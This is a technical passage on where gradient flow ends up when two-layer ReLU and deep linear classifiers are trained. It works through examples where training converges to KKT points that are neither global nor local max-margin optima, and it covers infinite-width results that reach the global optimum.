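and the training inputs are x_1 = (1, 1/4) and x_2 = (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. Suppose that the first neuron starts out active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is inactive on both.

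### What gradient flow does

The second neuron never moves, because it is off for both inputs and so receives no gradient.

Write w_1 = (p, q) for the first neuron. It is active on both inputs exactly when q > 4|p|, and its outputs are then a_1(q/4 + p) and a_1(q/4 − p). Let ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 be the exponential losses on the two examples. Gradient flow gives

dp/dt = a_1 (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2),

dq/dt = a_1 (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2)/4,

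da_1/dt = ℓ_1 (q/4 + p) + ℓ_2 (q/4 − p).

If p is positive, the first example has the larger output and the smaller loss, so p falls. If p is negative, the reverse holds and p rises. Either way |p| never grows, while q and a_1 only increase, so the neuron stays active on both inputs.

The loss then goes to zero. If it stayed above some positive level, q would grow at least linearly and both outputs would go to infinity, but then the loss would go to zero, which is a contradiction.

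Since p stays bounded, the outputs can only grow through a_1 and q. Gradient flow keeps a_1² − ‖w_1‖² constant, so a_1 and q go to infinity together and their ratio tends to 1. The rest of θ stays bounded and becomes negligible. In the limit, w_1 points along (0, 1), a_1 equals ‖w_1‖, and the second neuron is zero.

### The norm of the limit and the smallest possible norm

We scale this limit so that both examples have margin exactly 1. With w_1 = (0, c) and a_1 = c, the output on each input is c²/4, so c = 2 and the squared norm is 8. These weights satisfy the KKT conditions with λ_1 = λ_2 = 2.

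To compare this with other solutions, it helps to rewrite the norm. For any neuron,

a_j² + ‖w_j‖² = (|a_j| − ‖w_j‖)² + 2‖a_j w_j‖.

Call a neuron balanced if |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. A two-layer network whose neurons are all balanced has squared norm

‖θ‖² = 2 (‖a_1 w_1‖ + … + ‖a_m w_m‖),

and in any other network the left side is larger. The limit of training is always balanced, because the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays constant while ‖θ‖² goes to infinity. Optimal weights are balanced too, since one can multiply a_j by a positive number and divide w_j by it without changing the output. So only the lengths of the products u_j = a_j w_j matter.

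The network can also use a separate neuron for each input. The shortest vector u with u·x_1 = 1 is x_1/‖x_1‖² = (16/17, 4/17), which has length 4/√17. Its product with x_2 is −15/17, so this neuron is off for x_2. Its mirror image fits x_2 and is off for x_1. The total squared norm of the parameters is 16/√17, about 3.88.

No network of any width does better. The two constraints add up to Φ(θ; x_1) + Φ(θ; x_2) ≥ 2. A neuron that is active on one input contributes at most ‖u_j‖ times the length of that input, √17/4. A neuron active on both contributes at most ‖u_j‖ times the length of x_1 + x_2 = (0, 1/2), which is less. Hence

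2 ≤ (√17/4)(‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_m‖),

and ‖θ‖² ≥ 16/√17.

The two solutions also differ as functions. The trained network computes 4 max(0, z_2) for an input (z_1, z_2), so moving a training input down by 1/4 brings its output to zero. In the optimal network, a training input must move at least √17/4, about 1.03, for its output to reach zero.

### A better solution arbitrarily close by

A solution can be far from the global optimum and still be a local one. This one is not. For a small ε > 0, change the limit to

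w_1 = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), a_1 = 2, w_2 = (−√(2ε), 0), a_2 = √(2ε).

On x_1 the first neuron still gives 1 and the second is off. On x_2 the first neuron gives 1 − 2ε and the second adds 2ε. Both constraints hold, and the squared norm is

8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4,

which is below 8 for every ε between 0 and 16/17.

The KKT conditions still hold at the limit because the second neuron's output is a product of two factors that are both zero there, so any small change to its weights has zero first-order effect. But using the second neuron would lower the norm. Since λ_2 = 2, letting the first neuron fall short on x_2 by a small amount δ would reduce ½‖θ‖² by 2δ. A new neuron along x_2 can make up the shortfall while adding only δ/‖x_2‖, or about 0.97δ.

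Unlike a strict saddle of a smooth loss, this point is the limit for a region of starting points with positive volume, because the second neuron has exactly zero slope throughout the region. Vardi and colleagues note that the result also holds under small changes to the two inputs.

### How large the gap can be

Replace 1/4 by s, so that the inputs are (1, s) and (−1, s). The first neuron now needs c²s = 1, which gives squared norm 2/s. One neuron per input gives 4/√(1 + s²). The ratio of the two is

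√(1 + s²)/(2s).

It is 2.06 at s = 1/4 and about 50 at s = 0.01, and it grows without bound as s goes to 0. This happens because the single neuron then has to fit two almost opposite inputs with the small component they share.

If s is at least 1/√3 (about 0.58), the inputs are at most 120° apart. A neuron active on both inputs then contributes the most per unit of length, and the limit of training is the global optimum.

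### How often it happens, and what width changes

Vardi and colleagues state that standard random initializations meet the theorem's condition with constant probability, but give no figure. For uniformly random directions, the probability is 0.078², or about 0.6%. One neuron must be active on both inputs, and the directions that allow this form a sector of 28.1°, or 7.8% of the circle. The other must be inactive on both, and its directions form the opposite sector. The active neuron also needs a positive output weight, which halves the probability, but either neuron can be the active one, which doubles it. For general s the probability is (arctan(s)/π)², so the cases with the largest gaps are also the rarest. At s = 0.01 it is about one in 100,000.

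Other starts can end at the same solution, for example when the second neuron has a negative output weight and never grows. Suppose, as in Dana and colleagues' theorem, that |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start, so that output weights never change sign. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active on x_1 alone then stays that way, because x_1·x_2 is negative and moving towards x_1 lowers its response to x_2. It also grows about twice as fast, in proportion to its size, as a neuron pointing along (0, 1), so it rules out the bad limit. For m neurons the chance of ending there is therefore at most

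0.578^m − 0.539^m,

the probability that some neuron with a positive output weight starts active on both inputs and none starts active on exactly one. That is 4.4% at width 2, 0.2% at width 10 and about one in 77,000 at width 20.

These are shares of all starts, including those that never fit the data. In about 83% of starts at width 2, at least one input has no active neuron with a positive output weight. That input never gets one, so the network never fits the data. Among the remaining starts, the theorem's condition holds in nearly 4%.

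Spare neurons also change which points are local optima. Suppose θ̃ is a suboptimal solution of a two-layer problem, θ* is an optimal one, and the network has enough neurons at zero to hold a copy of θ*. For 0 < t ≤ 1, we can multiply θ̃ by √(1 − t) and put √t θ* into the spare neurons. The new outputs are weighted averages of the outputs of θ̃ and θ*, so every margin is still at least 1. The squared norm is (1 − t)‖θ̃‖² + t‖θ*‖², which is smaller than ‖θ̃‖² however small t is, so θ̃ is not a local optimum. Gradient flow can still converge to it, as it does in the two-neuron example.

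Width does not help if the data turn every neuron the same way early in training. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved this for leaky ReLU networks in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*. They take any linearly separable dataset, let w* be the unit vector of its maximum-margin linear classifier, and add three points with label +1. One is a large multiple of w*. The other two are εw* + Kw_⊥ and εw* − Kw_⊥, where w_⊥ is perpendicular to w*, K is large and ε is small, so they are almost opposite, like x_1 and x_2 when s is small. At every width m, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), gradient flow from a small enough initialization converges to a network that acts as a single leaky ReLU along w* and has a suboptimal margin. The theorem does not specify how small the initialization must be, and that may depend on the random draw.

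The same mechanism should work for plain ReLU neurons if one adds the input (0, 4), with label +1, to Vardi and colleagues' data. During early alignment, a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on x_1 soon becomes active on (0, 4) too. The force on it is then proportional to x_1 + (0, 4) = (1, 17/4), whose inner product with x_2 is 1/16. This is positive, so the neuron eventually becomes active on x_2 as well. All such neurons therefore turn towards (0, 1) while they are still small, and the squared norm should end at 8 whatever the width. The smallest possible squared norm is still 16/√17, because the network with one neuron for each of x_1 and x_2 already has output 32/17 on (0, 4), more than the required 1.

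An inactive neuron can do a different kind of damage when the neurons share weights. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied the network

max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g

on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. If gradient descent with a constant step size stays in the region |w| > |b|, then (|w|, b, g) converges in direction to (2, 0, −1), which is the global optimum of the margin problem. If b ever falls to −|w| or below, both neurons are off for all three inputs, and the loss stays above 1.9 forever. So this network either fits the data with the best margin or does not fit it, whereas in the two-neuron example the loss goes to zero and only the margin suffers.

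### When the limit is a local optimum

Vardi and colleagues also proved that the limiting KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights is a local optimum of the max-margin problem if, at that point, no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example.

The reason is that no neuron switches on or off for any training input when the weights change slightly. Near the limit, the margin constraints are therefore linear in the products u_j = a_j w_j, and the problem becomes

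minimize ‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_m‖ subject to these linear constraints,

which is convex. At the KKT point, each u_j/‖u_j‖ equals the sum of λ_i y_i x_i over the inputs on which neuron j is active. That is the KKT condition of the convex problem, so the limit is its global optimum. Nearby weights that satisfy the margin constraints also satisfy the linear ones, and by the norm identity their ½‖θ‖² is at least the sum of the ‖u_j‖. None of them can be shorter than the limit.

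The two-neuron example violates the condition because its second neuron is zero, but excluding zero neurons is not enough. In another example, the inputs are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all with label +1, and four neurons start with w_j = 2x_j and a_j = 2. Each w_j keeps pointing in the direction of x_j, and the limit, scaled to margin 1, is w_j = x_j and a_j = 1, with squared norm 8. No neuron is zero, but w_j · x_i is exactly 0 for the two inputs x_i perpendicular to w_j.

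We now rotate all four neurons slightly in the same direction and shorten them, so that w_1 = (ε, 1 − ε), w_2 = (1 − ε, −ε), and so on. Each neuron's output falls by ε on its own input and rises by ε on the next one round the circle. All the network's outputs are still 1, and the squared norm falls to 8 − 8ε + 8ε². The smallest possible squared norm is 4√2, about 5.66, reached for instance with two neurons along (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

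Here the norm falls in proportion to the size of the change, so even a first-order test could detect the improvement. The KKT conditions with the Clarke subdifferential do not rule out this point, because they only need to hold for some choice of slope between 0 and 1 at each kink. They hold with slope 0 and every λ_i equal to 1. This example depends on an exact initialization. A neuron that starts slightly tilted is active on a neighbouring input, which tilts it further.

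Even if every neuron's input is nonzero on every data point, the limit may be far from the global optimum. For example, suppose the data also includes the point (0, −1) with label +1, and the two neurons start at w_1 = (0, 3), a_1 = 3 and w_2 = (0, −2), a_2 = 2. The first neuron fits x_1 and x_2, the second fits the new point, and the limit has squared norm 10. This limit is a local optimum, but the squared norm is about 5.14 if one neuron fits x_1 and the other fits the remaining two points.

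Training can end at such a point without starting exactly in its direction. Lyu and colleagues proved, for homogeneous networks in general, that if the weights have a large enough norm and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the normalized margin, gradient flow converges to a direction with the same margin as that maximum.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, found suboptimal local optima in networks with one input coordinate and a bias for each neuron. With inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and alternating labels, four neurons that switch on or off exactly at the four inputs form a KKT point whose squared norm is 2.3 times the smallest possible. Drabik and colleagues report that this point is a strict local minimum but omit the verification. It does not meet Vardi and colleagues' condition, because each neuron's input is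 exactly zero on one example, so that condition is sufficient for a local optimum but not necessary.

They also showed that if the network has a skip connection whose weights do not count towards the norm, every KKT point is a global optimum, provided the labels switch at least three times along the line and the inputs meet a mild condition on where they lie relative to zero. But Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover networks with skip connections.

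Drabik and colleagues trained networks of several widths from 60 random starts per setting, using Adam and a small penalty on the squared weights. Without a skip connection, the best runs reached the global minimum of the penalized loss, but the average run typically ended well above it. With a skip connection, the runs consistently reached the minimum or came close. They leave open which KKT point gradient flow selects without a penalty or a skip connection, partly because the direction of the weights converges so slowly that the experiment is hard to run.

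## Linear networks: when depth, sparsity and weight sharing change the answer

The ReLU networks above miss the largest margin because some of their neurons are switched off. In a linear network no neuron can switch off, because each hidden neuron passes on its weighted input unchanged. A network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_L then computes

Φ(θ; x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x = β·x,

where the vector β, the linear predictor, is the product of the matrices. The loss is convex in β but not in the matrices, for the same reason that (ab − 1)² is not convex in a and b.

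Adding depth to a linear network does not let it compute any new functions. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that fully connected linear networks, and convolutional ones whose filters are as wide as the input, can represent every linear predictor at any depth. Training them therefore has the same infimum as training the linear predictor β directly. At least for the square loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global and every other stationary point is a saddle, according to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025). The architecture does, however, affect which classifier gradient descent selects.

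The architecture matters because the max-margin problem measures the length of θ, not of β. If L numbers have the product b, the sum of their squares is at least L|b|^(2/L), with equality when they all have the same absolute value. So the smallest ‖θ‖² that produces a given β is

- L‖β‖^(2/L) for a fully connected network, and
- L(|β_1|^(2/L) + … + |β_d|^(2/L)) for a diagonal network, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of L weights.

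Minimizing the first expression gives the ordinary max-margin classifier. At L = 2, minimizing the second gives the predictor with the smallest ℓ1 norm |β_1| + … + |β_d|, which tends to be sparse, with many entries equal to zero. For full-width convolutional networks, Gunasekar and colleagues obtained the same kind of penalty on the Fourier coefficients of β. These properties hold at the global optimum in θ, but a KKT point need not have them.

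### Fully connected networks

For fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches the global optimum of the max-margin problem once the loss is below the separability threshold.

Ji and Telgarsky had already proved that β converges in direction to the max-margin linear classifier, and that each W_l, divided by its norm, converges to a rank-one matrix v_l v_(l−1)ᵀ, where the v's are unit vectors. Such a layer responds only to the component of its input along v_(l−1), and its output lies along v_l, the direction the next layer responds to. Gunasekar and colleagues had earlier identified the same classifier as the limit, but only by assuming that the loss goes to zero and that both the weights and the gradients converge in direction.

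A network can compute the best predictor with longer weights than it needs, as the toy network does when run from (10, 0). Vardi and colleagues proved that this does not happen here. Neighbouring layers become balanced during training for the same reason as the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron, so all layers end up with equal norms. The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we scale the limit so that the margin is 1 and call the common norm C, then β has length C^L because the layers are aligned. By Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, no linear predictor with margin 1 is shorter.

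Any other weights with margin 1 produce a predictor of norm at least C^L. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, so the layers' norms multiply to at least C^L, and the sum of their squares is at least LC². The limit attains this bound.

For the two examples (3, 0) and (1, 1), both with label +1, the max-margin classifier (1/2, 1/2) has length 0.71. The smallest squared norm of the network's weights is therefore 1.41 with two layers and 2.38 with three, but the classifier is the same at every depth.

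### A diagonal network that ignores the better input

A diagonal network of depth 2 computes

Φ(θ; x) = a_1 b_1 x_1 + … + a_d b_d x_d,

so β_k = a_k b_k. Vardi and colleagues trained it on the single input (1, 2) with label +1, starting from a = b = (1, 0). The slope in a_2 is proportional to b_2 and the slope in b_2 is proportional to a_2. Both are zero at the start and remain zero forever.

The first pair grows without bound and the loss goes to zero. Scaled to margin 1, the limit direction is a = b = (1, 0), with squared norm 2. The weights a = b = (0, 1/√2) also give output 1, but their squared norm is 1.

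The limit is not a local optimum either. For any small ε > 0, the weights

a = b = (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2))

give the output (1 − ε) + 2·(ε/2) = 1 and have squared norm 2 − ε. The first-order test misses this for the same reason as in the two-neuron ReLU example.

In predictor space, training reaches β = (1, 0), which has ℓ1 norm 1. The smallest possible ℓ1 norm is 1/2, at (0, 1/2). The ordinary max-margin classifier is different again, at (1/5, 2/5). With the input (1, M) and the same start, the squared norm of the weights is still 2 while the optimum is 2/M, so the ratio between them, M, can be arbitrarily large.

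### Why non-zero neurons are enough at depth 2

Vardi and colleagues also proved that, for every linear network of depth 2 without shared weights, the limit is a global optimum if every hidden neuron has non-zero incoming weights at that limit. For diagonal networks, β then has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

The proof uses the same convex problem in the products u_j = a_j w_j as the proof for ReLU networks. Linear neurons never switch on or off, so the constraints are linear everywhere and the limit is a global optimum, not just a local one.

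Consider the vector λ_1 y_1 x_1 + … + λ_n y_n x_n, restricted to the input coordinates that feed neuron j. The convex problem in the products has two optimality conditions:

- if u_j is not zero, this vector must equal u_j/‖u_j‖, so its length is 1;
- if u_j is zero, its length must be at most 1.

The KKT conditions in θ imply the first but not the second, because they multiply the vector by weights that are zero. In the example, λ_1 = 1 and the second neuron's vector is 1·2 = 2, which is greater than 1. At the better solution (0, 1/2), λ_1 = 1/2 and the unused first neuron has the value 1/2, which is below 1.

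The assumption that no neuron is zero is restrictive for diagonal networks, although Vardi and colleagues consider it reasonable because gradient descent often ends without zero neurons in practice. It requires the multipliers to satisfy one equation for each input coordinate, which is generally impossible with fewer examples than coordinates. With the single training input (1, 2), for instance, λ_1 would have to satisfy both λ_1 = 1 and 2λ_1 = 1. The optimum then has zero neurons, as one would expect of a sparse predictor, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

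### Depth 3

With three or more layers, the limit can fail to be a local optimum even when no neuron is zero. One example is a diagonal network of depth 3 trained on the single input (1, 1) with label +1, with all six weights starting at 1. The two coordinates are interchangeable, so their weights stay equal throughout training. After scaling to margin 1, every weight in the limit is 2^(−1/3), and the squared norm is 6·2^(−2/3), about 3.78. Using only one coordinate achieves the same margin with three weights of size 1, for a squared norm of 3.

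If β = ((1 + ε)/2, (1 − ε)/2), the smallest squared norm is

3·2^(−2/3) ((1 + ε)^(2/3) + (1 − ε)^(2/3)),

which is largest at ε = 0. The even split is therefore the worst of all the ways to divide the output between the two coordinates, and any small shift in either direction improves it. At depth 2 the exponent is 1 instead of 2/3, the two terms always add up to 2, and every split is a global optimum. The products of three weights no longer lead to a convex problem, so the argument for depth 2 has no counterpart here.

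### Shared weights

A convolutional network applies the same weights to several patches of the input. Vardi and colleagues studied one with two patches of two coordinates each,

Φ(θ; x) = v_1 (w·x^(1)) + v_2 (w·x^(2)),

on the single input with patches x^(1) = (4, 1/√2) and x^(2) = (−4, 1/√2) and label +1. The start is w = (0, 1) and v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The large first coordinates of the patches have opposite signs. While v_1 = v_2, they cancel in the slope for w, and w never turns towards them. In the limit w and v have the same values as at the start, with squared norm 2, and both neurons respond to their patches with 1/√2, so neither is inactive.

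The network could use the large coordinates if the two output weights had opposite signs. With w along (1, 0) and v along (1, −1), the output per unit of ‖w‖‖v‖ is √32, about 5.66, compared with 1 at the limit. The smallest squared norm is therefore 2/√32, about 0.35. Solutions near the limit also improve on it. For small ε > 0, changing w to (√ε, 1 − ε) and v to (1/√2 + √ε/2, 1/√2 − √ε/2) raises the output from 1 to 1 + 3ε and lowers the squared norm from 2 to 2 − ε/2 + ε².

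This changes both layers at once, as any improvement must in a linear network. If all layers but one are held fixed, the output is linear in the remaining layer, so the max-margin problem for that layer alone is convex. The KKT conditions for the whole network include the conditions for this problem, so each layer of the limit is a global optimum given the others. This holds at any depth and with any pattern of missing or shared weights. In the diagonal example, a = (1, 0) is the shortest choice when b = (1, 0) is fixed.

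In a ReLU network, a layer may not be even locally optimal with the other layers held fixed. In the example with four neurons and four inputs, a small rotation of the neurons' input weights lowers the norm while the output weights stay fixed, so the first layer is not a local optimum. If every neuron's input is non-zero on every example, each layer is at least a local optimum.

The table lists results from Vardi and colleagues, all of which assume that the loss has fallen below the separability threshold. An entry of "none" means that the guarantee can fail even locally.

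| Architecture | Condition at the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth from 2 | no further condition | global | none |
| Depth 2, weights may be missing but not shared | no further condition | none | none |
| Same | non-zero weights in every hidden neuron | global | none |
| Same | non-zero input to every hidden neuron on every example | global | local |
| Depth 2, shared weights | same non-zero inputs | none | none |
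| Diagonal, depth 3 or more | same non-zero inputs | none | none |
| Any, each layer on its own | no further condition | global | none |
| Any, each layer on its own | same non-zero inputs | global | local |

### Whether random starts reach these points

Vardi and colleagues chose the initializations for their linear examples by hand and left open whether random initialization can lead to such points. But in the two-neuron ReLU example, a set of initializations with positive volume leads to the bad limit.

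The theorems that gradient descent avoids strict saddles do not settle this, because they cover only finite points. Lee and colleagues remark that their theorem is trivially true when the iterates have no limit, and the weights of a classifier that fits its data always grow to infinity. Newer work extends the theorems to more kinds of saddle, but also only at finite points. For example, the loss ½(abc − 1)² of a three-layer toy network has no curvature in any direction at the origin, so the origin is not a strict saddle. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) handles such points by magnifying the function near them and studying its leading term, here −abc, on a small sphere around the saddle. The result depends on the stationary points on the sphere where this term is zero or positive. If they are isolated and the term curves downward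 in some direction at each of them, gradient flow converges to the saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

Achour and colleagues conjecture that the points need not be isolated. That would matter for linear networks with full matrices, where rotating one layer's output and undoing the rotation in the next turns single stationary points into continuous families. They proved that the origin of a deep linear network with the square loss meets the curvature condition whenever the inputs and labels are correlated.

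For a single training example, avoidance theorems do apply to limits at infinity. Under the exponential loss, the weights θ move along the gradient of q, the label times the output. Because q is homogeneous, the direction θ/‖θ‖ follows the path of gradient ascent on q restricted to the unit sphere, at a varying speed. A limiting direction is therefore a finite point on the sphere, and Achour and colleagues' setting includes curved spaces of this kind. The three bad limits above all come from a single example, and at each of them q increases at second order along some direction on the sphere. They are therefore strict saddles for the ascent, so the set of starting weights that lead to them has zero volume.

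With several training examples, the direction of the parameters ascends a function that changes as their norm grows. The limit of this function is the normalized margin, which has kinks. There appears to be no general theorem that training from a random initialization avoids bad limiting directions in this case.

For diagonal networks of depth 2, a direct argument works on any dataset that the network has learned to classify. Under the exponential loss, the sum a_k + b_k grows at the relative rate

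g_k = e^(−q_1) y_1 x_1k + … + e^(−q_n) y_n x_nk,

where x_ik is coordinate k of input i, and the difference a_k − b_k shrinks at the same relative rate. If neither is zero at the start, neither can outgrow ‖θ‖, so on average |g_k| is at most the relative growth rate of ‖θ‖. Dividing the averages of the e^(−q_i) by that rate gives multipliers for which the vector of every neuron, including the zero neurons, has length at most 1. This is the condition missing from the KKT conditions in θ. The limit is therefore a global optimum, and β has the smallest ℓ1 norm, from every start except those with a_k = b_k or a_k = −b_k for some k.

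But getting there can take extremely long. If training on the input (1, 2) starts from a = b = (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), β_2 stays equal to 0.01β_1², and the output is β_1 + 2β_2. When the loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, β is about (17.1, 2.9), and the normalized margin is 0.57, compared with 0.5 at the bad limit and 1 at the optimum. The two entries of β become equal only when both are 100, where the output is 300 and the loss is about 10⁻¹³⁰.

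Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, analysed this effect for diagonal networks in general. The bias depends on how small the initial weights are relative to the accuracy of training, and some limits appear only at accuracies "well beyond" 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They found that at realistic scales and accuracies, the bias is more complex than any of the limits. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) describes a similar run for a multiclass classifier trained with cross-entropy loss. Three singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches particular directions, start so small that they behave as if they were zero. Over the period studied, training moves toward a point with a worse margin than the one where all singular values are equal.

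At depth 3, a nearly even split lasts even longer. On the input (1, 1), suppose the three weights of the first coordinate start at 1 and those of the second at 0.99. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the reciprocals of the two weight values constant. The first value becomes twice the second only when the first reaches 99. By then the output is over a million and the loss is around 10^(−474,000), so the network stays close to the even split in any run a computer could carry out.

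Depth-3 networks also have suboptimal limits, and training can reach them from random starts. On the input (1, 2), let the three weights of the first coordinate all start at c_1 > 0 and those of the second at c_2 > 0. If c_1 > 2c_2, the first coordinate's weights go to infinity while the second's stay bounded. The limit is β = (1, 0), whose weights have squared norm 3, although β = (0, 1/2) can be represented with squared norm 3·(1/2)^(2/3), about 1.89. If c_1 and c_2 are uniformly random between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/4. Small differences between the layers do not change the outcome.

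This limit is a local optimum. Moving a small amount δ of β into the second coordinate reduces the squared norm of the first coordinate's weights by about 4δ but increases that of the second's by 3δ^(2/3), which is larger when δ is small. At depth 2 the reduction is also 4δ but the increase is only 2δ, so almost every initialization escapes this limit. The sparser bias of deeper diagonal networks thus comes with local optima, and which one training reaches depends on the initial weights.

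## Infinitely wide classifiers and special data: the global maximum margin

Some two-layer networks with a nonlinearity reach the global optimum of the max-margin problem. This has been proved for infinite width, and for finite width when the data has a special structure.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved the infinite-width result for the logistic loss. Their 2018 theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the distribution of neurons converges, but the weights of a classifier that fits its data grow without limit.

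### A convex problem over distributions

As in the 2018 theorem, the network's output is the average of its m neurons' contributions φ(v; x), where v = (a, w) and φ(v; x) = a max(0, w·x) for ReLU neurons. The contributions are homogeneous of order 2, so a neuron of length r in the direction η contributes r²φ(η; x). The output therefore depends only on how the neurons' squared length is spread over the directions. Let ν be this spread, in which neuron j puts the amount r_j²/m at its direction η_j. Then

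Φ(θ; x) = ∫ φ(η; x) dν(η),

and the total amount in ν is ‖θ‖²/m.

The variation norm of a function f is the smallest total amount of any ν that produces f. For ReLU networks, it is twice the smallest total length of the products a_j w_j over all ways of writing f as a plain sum of neurons. In Vardi and colleagues' example with two ReLU neurons, the trained network computes a function with variation norm 8, while the best classifier's is 16/√17, about 3.88.

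The max-margin problem for this norm is to choose ν, with total amount 1, so that the smallest of the numbers

y_i ∫ φ(η; x_i) dν(η)

is as large as possible. Each of these numbers is linear in ν, and the smallest of several linear functions is concave. Maximizing a concave function over a convex set is a convex problem, so every local optimum is global. With a fixed number of neurons the set is not convex, because averaging two networks of m neurons can require 2m neurons.

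Some optimal ν uses at most n directions, by Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls. A network with one neuron per example can therefore represent the best classifier, and extra width only helps gradient flow find it.

### The theorem and its conditions

Let p_i be example i's share of the total exponential loss, or the corresponding share of the gradient for the logistic loss. Chizat and Bach proved that if the shares p_i and the normalized distribution ν/(total amount) both converge, the limit of the distribution solves the convex max-margin problem. The classifier then has the largest normalized margin of any two-layer network of the same type, whatever its width. The theorem has these further conditions:

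- The contribution φ is homogeneous of order 2, and for every neuron there is another with the opposite output.
- At the start, there are neurons in every direction. A Gaussian initialization has this property at infinite width.
- φ is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that does not change abruptly. Squared ReLU neurons, which output ±max(0, w·x + b)² with a fixed sign, qualify. ReLU neurons do not.
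- The network can fit any labels on the training inputs. For ReLU and squared ReLU neurons, this only requires that no two inputs coincide.

Unlike Lyu and Li's theorem, this one does not assume that training has already classified every example correctly. The proof shows that the loss goes to zero. But the theorem assumes convergence, and Chizat and Bach say that proving convergence is an open question.

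They have only a partial result for ReLU networks. It assumes a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, with the two classes a positive distance apart. It also needs a convergence assumption that they call "arguably too strong".

### Why neurons in every direction remove the bad KKT points

Define, for any direction η,

H(η) = p_1 y_1 φ(η; x_1) + … + p_n y_n φ(η; x_n).

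H(η) is the rate at which a small neuron in direction η would improve the weighted margins. A distribution ν is a global optimum if and only if there are shares p_i, positive only for examples with the smallest margin, such that ν uses only directions where H reaches its maximum over the whole sphere. The KKT conditions in the weights are weaker, because they require only that H be stationary at each direction in use and have the same value at all of them, and that value need not be the maximum.

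In the two-neuron example, the inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), and both shares are 1/2 at the limit of training. The one neuron in use has w along (0, 1), where H is 1/8. For a neuron with w along (1, 1/4), H is √17/16, about 0.26. The network has no neuron in that direction, so gradient flow never reaches the better direction.

Gradient flow turns each neuron uphill on H. Dividing the gradient by the loss changes the speed of training but not its path, and the neuron's squared length then grows at the relative rate 4H(η). Let M be the maximum of H in the limit. One can choose a small c > 0 so that, late in training, no neuron leaves the region where H is at least M − c. The squared length inside this region then grows at a relative rate of at least 4(M − 2c), while the squared length where H is below M − 4c grows at a rate of at most 4(M − 3c), so the latter's share of the total goes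 to zero. Since c can be arbitrarily small, all of the squared length is, in the limit, in directions where H is maximal.

The proof uses the starting condition only once, to ensure that the region is not empty. As in the 2018 proof, neurons remain in every direction because φ is smooth. If all neurons start identical, they stay identical, and the limit is usually not optimal.

The better neurons may dominate only very late in training. In the example, the growth rate is 1/2 for neurons along (0, 1) and about 1.03 for neurons along the two inputs, so the squared length along the inputs grows like the 2.06th power of the squared length along (0, 1). Suppose that when the outputs are about 1, the neurons along the two inputs, divided equally between them, have one hundredth of the squared length of those along (0, 1). The two squared lengths are equal only after the one along (0, 1) has grown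 77-fold, when the outputs are about 235 and the loss is around 10⁻¹⁰².

Chizat and Bach show that the normalized margin of a finite network approaches the maximum as the width and the training time both go to infinity, in either order. Their theorem gives no rate, and they do not estimate the width needed. According to Lyu and colleagues, Ji and Telgarsky extended the argument to finite networks, but only when the width is exponential in the input dimension.

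### Training only the output layer

If the input weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights train, the network is a linear classifier on m fixed features. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, the output weights then converge in direction to a max-margin solution. As the width grows, the classifier becomes a kernel support vector machine, a classical convex method.

The two kinds of training minimize different norms of the same type of function. Write

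f(x) = ∫ c(w) max(0, w·x) dτ(w),

where τ is the uniform distribution over unit vectors w. Training the output layer minimizes the integral of c², and training both layers minimizes the integral of |c|, as Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, explain in a review of these results. To approximate a single neuron, set c to 1/δ on a small cap that contains a fraction δ of the sphere. The integral of |c| is 1 for every δ, but the integral of c² is 1/δ, which goes to infinity as the cap shrinks. The kernel norm thus excludes single neurons and favours smooth functions, while the variation norm allows functions built from a few neurons.

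Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using ReLU networks of 1,000 neurons. The class depended only on the first two input coordinates, which fell into nine small discs on a 3 × 3 grid, each with a random label. All other coordinates were noise. In two dimensions, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, and training only the output layer gave smooth ones. In higher dimensions, they varied the number of examples with the dimension fixed at 15, and varied the dimension with the number of examples fixed at 256. Training both layers gave lower test error, averaged over 20 runs.

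They also proved a bound on the error for new inputs, which grows as a power of the ratio between the size of the inputs and the gap between the classes. For this data, the exponent is about 2.5 for the variation norm, because two coordinates determine the class, and about 9 for the kernel norm in 15 dimensions. With 256 examples, even the smaller bound is far above 1, ignoring constants, so it may explain the trend but not the measured errors.

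The neurons in these networks were far from covering every direction. In 15 dimensions each neuron has 17 weights, including a bias and an output weight. A random direction in 17 dimensions has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling within 45° of a given one, so 1,000 neurons leave large gaps. The classifiers still behaved much as the theorem predicts, so training on such data probably needs much less than full coverage.

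Another run, in two dimensions, started from weights with a standard deviation of 40 and used small steps. The classifier first approached the max-margin solution for the tangent kernel, as in lazy training, and much later approached the one for the variation norm.

### Orthogonally separable data

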